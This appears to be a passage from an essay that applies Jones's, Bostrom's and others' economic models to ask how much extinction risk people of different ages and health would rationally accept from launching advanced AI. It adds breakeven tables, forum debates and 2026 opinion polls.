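Here consumption c is 1 for the average American today, and being dead has a utility of zero. The constant ū raises the utility of being alive above zero. Jones chooses ū to fit the usual American estimate that a 40-year-old's life, with 40 years left, is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. That is roughly six times the $40,000 an average person consumes in a year, so an average year today has a utility of 6. This makes ū equal to 6 for logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and 7 for γ = 2.

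Bostrom assumes that life after AI could be twice as good, which is hard to achieve through income alone. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds about 0.7 to utility, without limit, but making life twice as good would take a 400-fold rise in income. With a curvature of 2, utility can never exceed 7, so even infinite income would make a year only a sixth better.

### Jones's cutoffs

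Jones describes a social planner who adds up everybody's utility. But the formula is the same for a selfish person with a 1% yearly chance of dying and a 1% discount rate, so Jones's cutoffs are also that person's break-even points.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
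| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If utility is exactly logarithmic, the first entry in the last column becomes 100%, because infinite income would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a curvature above 1.

The best-known number from the paper, a one-in-three chance of extinction, comes from a simpler model. In that model, people choose how long to run a dangerous AI, and each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. They should stop when a year of life has become worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss from another year of use then equals the gain. With logarithmic utility, this happens after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and the total risk has reached 33%. With a utility curvature of 2, it happens after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly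 risk is 2%, nobody should run the AI. The 33% is the total risk at the best stopping point, and the same person would accept a risk of up to 40% if offered the whole 55-fold increase as a single gamble.

### Why extra years escape the limit

Halving the death rate raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29% when the curvature is 2. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra income can only improve years a person already has, and each improvement is smaller than the last. An extra year adds the full utility of being alive, which is 6 or more, however rich the person is. With a curvature of 2, infinite income for life is worth as much as living a sixth longer at today's income. That is ten years for the 20-year-old, one year for the 85-year-old and two months for the terminally ill patient.

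With strong curvature, the cutoffs level off near 25% because nearly all the gain then comes from the extra years. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate of death and discounting from 2% to 1.5%. For someone whose yearly utility never changed, this would make the rest of life worth a third more, so they would accept a risk of up to 25%, or up to 50% without discounting.

Halving the death rate in Jones's model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, but only because the model assumes the same death rate at every age. Halving actual US death rates would give a 20-year-old just seven or eight more years. Without discounting or any gain in income, the breakeven risk would be about 11% for the 20-year-old, 35% for the 85-year-old and 50% for the patient.

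### The breakeven by age

Jones models a representative person of no particular age, but his utility function also works for people with different numbers of years left. The calculations below are not in his paper.

A one-off rise in living standards gives everyone the same breakeven if income would otherwise stay flat. If consumption is multiplied by k at once, logarithmic utility rises from 6 to 6 + ln k in every remaining year, and the number of years cancels out:

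x = ln k/(6 + ln k).

Doubling everyone's income would justify a 10% risk at any age, and a tenfold increase would justify 28%.

Faster growth is different because its benefits build up. After t years of growth at rate g, logarithmic utility is 6 + gt. Over L remaining years this adds up to 6L + gL²/2, assuming for simplicity that people live exactly as long as expected and do not discount. A person is indifferent between 10% growth with the risk and 2% growth without it when

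(1 − x) × (6L + 0.05L²) = 6L + 0.01L², which gives x = 1 − (6 + 0.01L)/(6 + 0.05L).

For the 20-year-old, L is 60 and the breakeven is 1 − 6.6/9, or 27%. For the 85-year-old it is 1 − 6.06/6.3, or 4%, and for the patient 1 − 6.01/6.05, or 0.7%. If the launch fails, each of them loses all their remaining years, but the gain from growth rises with the square of those years.

| Curvature | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
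|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 27% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Stronger curvature removes most of the 20-year-old's advantage, because the high income of their later decades adds little utility. At a curvature of 3, the 85-year-old would accept slightly more risk than the 20-year-old.

The 27% also assumes that growth stays at 10% for 60 years, which would make the 20-year-old about 400 times richer. If growth returned to 2% after ten years, the 20-year-old's breakeven would be 10%, while the other two breakevens would hardly change. The value of a year of life matters less. In Jones's later work, average consumption is $56,000, so a year of life valued at $250,000 is worth about 4.5 times consumption instead of six. With that ratio, the 20-year-old's breakeven would be 32% and the 85-year-old's 5%.

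Discounting at 3% lowers the 20-year-old's breakeven risk only from 27% to 21%, because much of the extra income arrives within a few decades. The same rate cut their breakeven for a 1,400-year life from 96% to 15%. A young person who discounts at 3% and has logarithmic utility should therefore accept a higher risk for fast growth than for a life of many centuries.

The next table compares faster growth with a modest gain in life expectancy, using logarithmic utility without discounting.

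| What success brings | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 27% | 4% | 0.7% |
| 20 extra years, with ordinary growth | 27% | 78% | 95% |
| Both | 51% | 81% | 96% |

The 20-year-old values the two prizes almost equally. For the patient, fast growth is worth next to nothing unless medicine also improves.

Present income matters as well as age. Jones points out that poor people gain more from each extra dollar and so have more reason to gamble. With a curvature of 2, a 20-year-old who consumes half the American average would accept a 12% risk for faster growth, about twice the risk accepted by one with average consumption. However, the formula gives implausible results at very low incomes. It rates life on less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, as worse than death, although many people live on less and plainly want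 to go on living.

### Growth that would happen anyway

Jones's simpler model assumes no growth without AI. Houlden, in a forum post that extends *The A.I. Dilemma*, adds ordinary growth of 2% and lets the risk arise over time. With these changes, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 in the nearly logarithmic case with a 1% yearly risk.

Ordinary growth mainly affects the 20-year-old's answer. The 20-year-old would accept a 33% risk for growth of 10% if income would not otherwise grow, and a 27% risk if it would. For the other two people, the difference is at most about one percentage point.

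The young have the higher breakeven when AI makes income grow faster, but the order of ages can reverse again if AI makes everyone rich immediately. If AI brought infinite income on the day of the launch and the curvature were 2, the breakeven would be 8% for the 20-year-old, 13.5% for the 85-year-old and 14% for the patient. The 20-year-old would eventually have received a good part of the benefit from ordinary growth, but the other two would not live long enough to do so.

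The upper limit on utility may be too low. In a footnote, Houlden passes on an argument from the economist Phil Trammell that new products could raise it. Someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine or electronics, and AI might invent goods that no amount of money can buy today. If such goods raised the limit from 7 to 14 and infinite income came at once, an average person would accept a risk of more than 50% at any age.

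Houlden also considers pausing to make AI safer. In his examples, a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk by 5% or 10% often lowers welfare, because it postpones growth. A selfish 20-year-old with logarithmic utility would accept a delay for a small improvement in safety. If launching today carried a 20% risk, they would wait a year if that lowered the risk by about half a percentage point.

### Much lower limits, and later catastrophes

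In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a planner should accept almost no risk if curvature is above 1. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% with logarithmic utility, 0.28% at a curvature of 1.5, and about one in 90,000 at a curvature of 2.

These low figures result partly from the high value the model places on a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, instead of using Jones's constant to match what people pay to avoid risk. Their results imply that a year of life is worth about 11 times yearly consumption with logarithmic utility, but more than 400 times at a curvature of 1.5. With Jones's value of six times yearly consumption, the same growth and discount rates would give a limit of about 16% instead of 0.28%. Their near-zero limits are therefore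 a poor guide to what a self-interested person would accept, unless that person values a year of life at many millions of dollars.

Their results with logarithmic utility are closer to Jones's. With 30% growth, patience raises the acceptable risk from 34% at a 5% discount rate to 69% at 1%. A lower discount rate has much the same effect as a longer life, since both give more weight to the distant years, when growth has made people richest.

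Growiec and Prettner also consider catastrophes that come long after AI has taken control. With logarithmic utility, their planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 42 years later. A selfish person cares about a delayed catastrophe only if they might live to see it. If growth rises to 10% at once but any extinction comes 20 years later, the 20-year-old's breakeven rises from 27% to 36%. The 85-year-old and the patient should accept any risk, because they will almost certainly have died by then. A delay therefore gives the oldest and sickest people the highest breakevens even when AI doesn't improve their health.

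### What safety is worth to each person

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks what people should pay to make it safer. His main calculation ignores future generations. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

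The average person in Jones's model is 40 and faces a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending on safety can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the ten years. When he varies the assumptions at random, the average recommended share is 8.1%, although a third of the combinations justify no spending.

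Jones values a life in proportion to its remaining years, so the calculation is easy to extend to other ages. The first two rows of the table use his value of $250,000 per remaining year of life, without discounting, and the third uses his full equation.

| | 20-year-old | Jones's 40-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of avoiding a 1% risk today | $150,000 | $100,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 |
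| Value of avoiding a 1% risk in ten years | $125,000 | $75,000 | Under $3,000 | Almost nothing |
| Yearly spending on safety, as a share of income | 21% | 15.8% | None | None |

By his equation, anyone with less than about 17 years left should pay nothing to reduce a risk that is ten years away. For an immediate risk, the dollar amounts differ mainly because younger people have more years of income ahead. With logarithmic utility and no growth, each of the three would give up about 6% of their income for the rest of their life to avoid a 1% risk of dying today.

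But the spending shares are probably too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income. In Jones's model, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which by his valuation is worth only 0.4 of a year's income to the 40-year-old. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare the whole benefit with one year of the cost instead of ten.

If all ten years count, the 40-year-old should spend nothing until the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and the 20-year-old nothing until it exceeds 1.4%. The shares in the table would then be right for a 10% risk instead of a 1% risk. A survey of AI researchers that Jones cites gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so a 10% risk is still within the range of expert opinion. In a January 2026 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Jones said he couldn't give an exact figure for how much to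 spend, but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That is true for the 20-year-old if the risk is more than a few percent. It is true for the 85-year-old and the patient only if they care about people who will outlive them.

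## One launch date for people of different ages and health

Every breakeven so far is for one person deciding alone, but a launch would affect everyone at once. If AI were launched today for the terminally ill patient, the 20-year-old who would rather wait for safer AI would face the risk too.

Suppose again that a launch today carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, which falls by 5% a year, and that success immediately brings 1,400 years of life. The table shows each person's life expectancy for four launch dates.

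| Launch date | Risk at launch | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 700 years | 700 years | 700 years |
| In 2 years | 45% | 770 years | 550 years | 105 years |
| In 10 years | 30% | 980 years | 190 years | 1 year |
| In 34 years | 9% | 1,220 years | 10 years | 1 year |

Waiting 34 years is best for the 20-year-old and adds about 520 years to their life expectancy, but it takes about 690 years from the 85-year-old's. A compromise, such as launching in ten years, doesn't help much because it is too late for the patient and far too dangerous for the 20-year-old.

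In 2023, a forum writer said they wanted people to build AGI at the last moment that would still save them and those close to them. The writer thought a launch would probably save or kill everyone alive at the time, so the main remaining conflict was between age groups, over who would die before the launch. The writer saw little room for a bargain, because nobody could fairly compensate the people who would die waiting. Those people might try to build AGI themselves, but would probably lack the resources.

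Cryonics comes closest to compensating the patient. If it had a 20% chance of working, a launch in 34 years would give the patient an average of about 255 years of life instead of one. But one commenter had a 95-year-old grandfather in India who would not sign up and had no suitable facility nearby.

Some readers found the writer's view repellent, and one compared it to a cartoon villain's morality. Another replied that such villains don't usually want immortality for everyone. A third objected that the writer was choosing a date to suit particular people, and ignoring both those who would die sooner and those whom a rushed launch might kill. This third objection is a fair criticism of the writer's motive, but any launch date, including a late one chosen for safety, favours some ages over others.

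### The average person's death rate

Bostrom avoids the conflict in most of his models by using one average person with 40 years left and a 2.5% chance of dying each year. But he also writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion.

The lower figure is the right one for choosing a launch date that maximises the total years lived by everyone now alive, because the people who miss a launch delayed by a year are those who die in that year, 0.76% of the population. The 2.5% rate would be correct if everyone had the same constant risk of dying each year. But most people are young enough to have very little chance of dying soon, even though they have about 40 years left on average.

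The correction lowers the launch-now threshold from about 32% to about 12% when the risk falls by 5% a year. With a 3% discount rate and a life after AI that is twice as good, the threshold falls less, from 37% to 25%.

Using the real population instead of Bostrom's average person also changes the best launch date. Without discounting, the average person should launch at once if the risk is 20% and wait about nine years if it is 50%. For the real population, the best waits are about eight years at 20% risk and 20 years at 50%. These figures assume that, as people now alive age, their death rate rises to about 1.2% a year over the next two decades.

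Even the corrected average describes few people well. A threshold of 12% is about right for a 58-year-old American, but a 40-year-old's is between 2% and 3%, and about half of the world's adults are under 40. If the risk today were 10%, launching immediately would give the people now alive the most years of life in total, but most adults would do better to wait.

Haggstrom thinks a launch should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. In the forum comments, Bostrom said that one can study how a choice would affect different people without settling who should make it. That is true, but the launch date depends heavily on how the decision is made. At a 12% risk, the total count favours launching today, while a self-interested 40-year-old, who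 would be close to the deciding voter, should want to wait roughly ten years.

### How much risk a year is worth

Forum users have argued about a simpler form of the same trade, asking how much a year's delay must reduce extinction risk to be worth it. A figure of one percentage point came up repeatedly. By the total count, if the risk is 20%, the delay must reduce it by about half a point. With Bostrom's 2.5% death rate, the required reduction would be almost two points.

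One critic argued that anyone who consistently accepted a 1% risk to avoid each year of delay would probably cause human extinction within a century. The arithmetic is right, since a 1% risk every year compounds to 63% over 100 years. But another user replied that someone who wanted people now alive to reach 1,000 would have no reason to keep taking such risks after a successful launch. That reply works if AI is dangerous only once, as Bostrom assumes, but not if every new system brings its own risk, or if AI carries a risk every year it runs, as in Jones's simpler model.

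Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 5% of its current level. Someone who will wait another year only if it cuts the risk by at least one percentage point should launch after about 18 years, when the risk is 20%. Someone who will wait for a cut of a tenth of a point should launch after 63 years, when the risk is 2%, but almost none of today's adults over 40 would live that long.

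The user who favoured a tenth of a percentage point thought it close to ordinary moral opinion, because people care more about their children growing up than about defeating old age. An opponent thought ordinary opinion was nearer to one percentage point, because societies spend more on health care than on preventing extinction. The first user answered that societies also spend very little on preventing ageing. The opponent replied that campaigns against smoking and air pollution slow the damage of ageing, even though they aren't described as anti-ageing measures. A third user doubted that any government would knowingly accept even a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AGI a year earlier.

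Spending is poor evidence for any of these figures, because nobody has offered voters a choice between extinction risk and a cure for ageing. The two main opponents also disagreed about how much a pause would reduce the risk. One thought a well-timed five-year pause could halve it, while the other doubted that even a long delay would reduce it by more than a tiny amount. Halving a 20% risk over five years would cut it by an average of two percentage points a year, enough to justify the pause at either exchange rate. Neither rate would justify a pause that hardly reduced the risk.

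### Priority for the worse off

Adding up years counts a year for one person the same as a year for anyone else. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the worst off have less to lose and more to gain, and because the old and the sick are less able to wait for the risk to fall.

Giving one group extra weight changes the average death rate in the launch-now formula. Suppose that 90% of people have a 0.2% yearly chance of dying and the other 10% have a 5.8% chance, which matches the real average of 0.76%. Counting the high-risk group twice raises the threshold from 12% to 18%, while counting the low-risk group twice lowers it to between 7% and 8%.

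Bostrom's 32% requires counting the high-risk group about six times as much as everyone else. His supposedly neutral model therefore already gives much more weight to people who are close to death, and adjusting his published dates to give them priority would count their claim twice.

The argument also depends on how we measure who is worse off. The next table applies three of Bostrom's measures to the three people, assuming the patient is 50.

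| What makes someone worse off | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer years left | 60 | 6 | 1 | The patient, then the 85-year-old |
| Fewer years lived | 20 | 85 | 50 | The 20-year-old, then the patient |
| Shorter total life | 80 | 91 | 51 | The patient, then the 20-year-old |

Giving priority to people with fewer years left favours an early launch, while giving it to people who have lived fewer years favours a later one. Bostrom rejects the second kind of priority with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose merely for having lived fewer years.

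Counting total lifespan gives the two patients equal claims, and Bostrom finds this measure more plausible. He expects it to favour an earlier launch in wealthy countries, because young people there will benefit from decades of medical progress and so live longer in total than most people who are old now. He thinks people aged about 80 have the shortest total life expectancy. He finds the effect unclear in poor countries, where many children die young.

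His claim about wealthy countries holds only if death rates fall faster than they have lately in the United States. If they keep falling by 0.7% a year, as they did between 2019 and 2025, a 20-year-old can expect to live to about 84. An 80-year-old can already expect to reach about 89, having survived the risks of earlier ages. At that pace, total lifespan gives more weight to the young than to the old, and so favours a later launch. The patient still gets the most weight of the three.

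Bostrom ranks people by how long they would live without a launch. But a failed launch would leave the 20-year-old with a total life of 20 years and the 85-year-old with one of 85. Someone who cares most about preventing very short lives would therefore have a further reason for caution, whichever group is worse off today. (The full cup view, on which years after 70 add little, would strengthen this reason.)

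Poverty is a clearer reason to launch early. Bostrom argues that people in the poorest countries have fewer years left on average than people in the richest, even though they are younger, because their life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower. Poor people would then gain more on average from an early launch, provided that the new medicine reached them.

### Many deaths for a few long lives

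The forum reader who compared the 97% breakeven to killing many people to benefit a few started from the premise that the risk can also mean the share of humanity that dies. On that premise, a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the second launch monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could rebuild. The reader concluded that the first launch must be even worse.

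Bostrom pointed to the limits of the now-or-never model and answered that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the consequences are the same. A lottery would also produce very unequal outcomes, which some people object to even when everyone has had the same chance.

The reader replied that Bostrom's later models have the same problem at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, his average person should launch when it is still 32%. With the corrected death rate, that person should launch after about 20 years, when the risk is 18%. The equivalent deal, in which 18% of people are certain to die, would kill more than a billion people, so the correction makes the objection less dramatic but doesn't answer it.

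But about 1.4 billion of the people now alive would die of other causes during those 20 years, and a launch at an 18% risk would then kill another 1.2 billion on average. An immediate launch at a 50% risk would kill an average of 4.1 billion. Waiting therefore leads to fewer deaths, but most of the people who die during the wait would be old or ill, and an immediate launch would have given each of them an even chance of a very long life.

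For a purely selfish person who faces the same odds either way, the gamble and the certain deal are equally good, so the objection doesn't change anyone's breakeven. It applies to imposing that breakeven on other people, and it is strongest when the people choosing the launch date differ in age from those bearing the risk.

### Whether the launch would ever come

Launch need not be postponed forever, even in a population where some people die each year and others are born. If the death rate stays at 0.76% a year, the highest risk worth accepting stays at 12%. A risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year reaches 12% after about 28 years. That is eight years later than the best date for people alive today, because births keep the population young.

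The wait grows longer if younger people keep replacing the decision-makers as they age. A group of 40-year-olds who decide once, for themselves, should wait about 22 years. If the decision always belonged to people who were 40 at the time, the launch would come after nearly 60 years. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay. He worries more about delay under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

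Another reader objected that the same reasoning is too reckless. The reader argued that if earlier generations had cared only about themselves, they would have staked everything on very small chances of immortality and probably caused human extinction. That gamble would have made sense for them only if its chance of success was large enough and better than what they could get by waiting. But under the now-or-never formula, even the 20-year-old would accept a 4.3% chance of success, so the worry is reasonable for any generation that believes it has no later chance.

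### Grandchildren and parents

An 85-year-old who loves a grandchild may want a later launch than their own interests suggest. Bostrom points out that young people also love parents and grandparents who have less time left, so concern for family might be "roughly a wash". He finds the effect of friendship unclear, since very old people may have outlived many friends and very young people have not yet made many.

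Within a particular family, the interests of old and young need not balance. Suppose the 85-year-old cares about a 20-year-old grandchild as much as about themselves, and the risk starts at 50%. Launching today gives the two of them 1,400 expected years of life in total, compared with about 1,230 if the launch comes in 34 years, so the grandparent should still want AI now. With two such grandchildren, the family's total is 2,100 years if AI launches today and about 2,450 after waiting 34 years, so the grandparent should prefer to wait.

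Concern for family can also make a young person want AI sooner. A 20-year-old who cared about a terminally ill parent as much as about themselves should want to launch today at a 50% risk of catastrophe, although the best date for the 20-year-old alone is 34 years away.

Across a whole population, the balance depends on the birth rate. If every couple has two children, a child has two parents and four grandparents, while a grandparent has two children and four grandchildren. Each has six close relatives in the other generations, which supports Bostrom's view. If every couple has one child, the child still has six such relatives, but a grandparent has only two. Concern for family then gives the young more weight and favours a later launch. In societies with large families, the old would gain weight instead. (This leaves out siblings and relatives who have already died.)

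Nothing similar offsets Haggstrom's concern for future generations, because people who don't exist yet can't care about today's old and ill in return. Even a grandparent with only one grandchild might refuse a 50% risk of catastrophe to protect future great-grandchildren.

### What people of different ages say

American polls show no sign that older people are the keenest to speed up AI, though they would be if people judged it by the models in earlier sections. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, between 61% and 65% of every age group said AI was advancing too quickly. In May, YouGov (2026) found a larger difference in the opposite direction from the models' prediction, with 79% of people aged 65 and over saying AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults under 30. Only 2% of all respondents said it was moving too slowly.

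Opinions about AI's effects are less consistent.

| Poll, 2026 | Question | Adults under 30 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | AI will harm society over 20 years | 48% | 35% |
| Pew Research Center | AI will benefit society over 20 years | 14% | 15% |
| Pew Research Center | AI will harm them personally | 37% | 28% |
| Pew Research Center | AI will benefit them personally | 20% | 17% |
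| Pew Research Center | Not sure how AI will affect them personally | 12% | 29% |
| YouGov | AI is moving too fast | 64% | 79% |

In Pew's survey, the younger group was more likely to expect harm. Part of that gap reflects uncertainty among older people, since they were no more likely than the young to expect benefits. In YouGov's poll, however, adults under 30 were the most optimistic age group, at 33%. An earlier YouGov (2026) poll in February also found that younger adults were more likely to trust AI.

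Some of young people's worry about AI is about jobs. In YouGov's May poll, 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families relied on. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about AI and jobs. CBS News (2026), however, found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Worries about jobs have little to do with extinction or longer life.

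The public is less divided about whether to be cautious. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Majorities in all the groups compared wanted caution, though voters disagreed about who should regulate AI. If majority consent is required, as Haggstrom proposes, there is little sign of it in the United States.

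The polls asked about AI in general, not about a launch that might cure ageing or kill everyone, so they don't refute the models. Only 20% of people aged 65 and over told Pew they had heard a lot about chatbots, so probably few of them have considered what superintelligence might do for their life expectancy. Someone who expects no new medicine from AI has nothing to gain from an earlier launch, however old they are.

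An older person could also accept the models and still want AI to slow down. A 65-year-old American has a yearly death rate of about 1.3%, which puts their threshold at about 19% if the risk falls by 5% a year. Someone that age who believed the risk was 30% should want to wait. People with much less time to live would provide the clearest test, but Pew Research Center and YouGov report their results by age, not health. The studies of cancer patients show that many would accept harsh treatment for a small chance of a cure, but they were risking only their own lives.

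Bostrom suggests that stated views may also differ from self-interest because people adjust their answers to what others find acceptable. The forum writer who wanted AGI at the last possible moment reported meeting suspicion or hostility the few times they had said so in person, and wondered how many others secretly agreed. An anonymous survey could find out by asking people of different ages and states of health what risk of everyone dying they would accept for a much longer life, then asking again after telling them their families would face the same risk.
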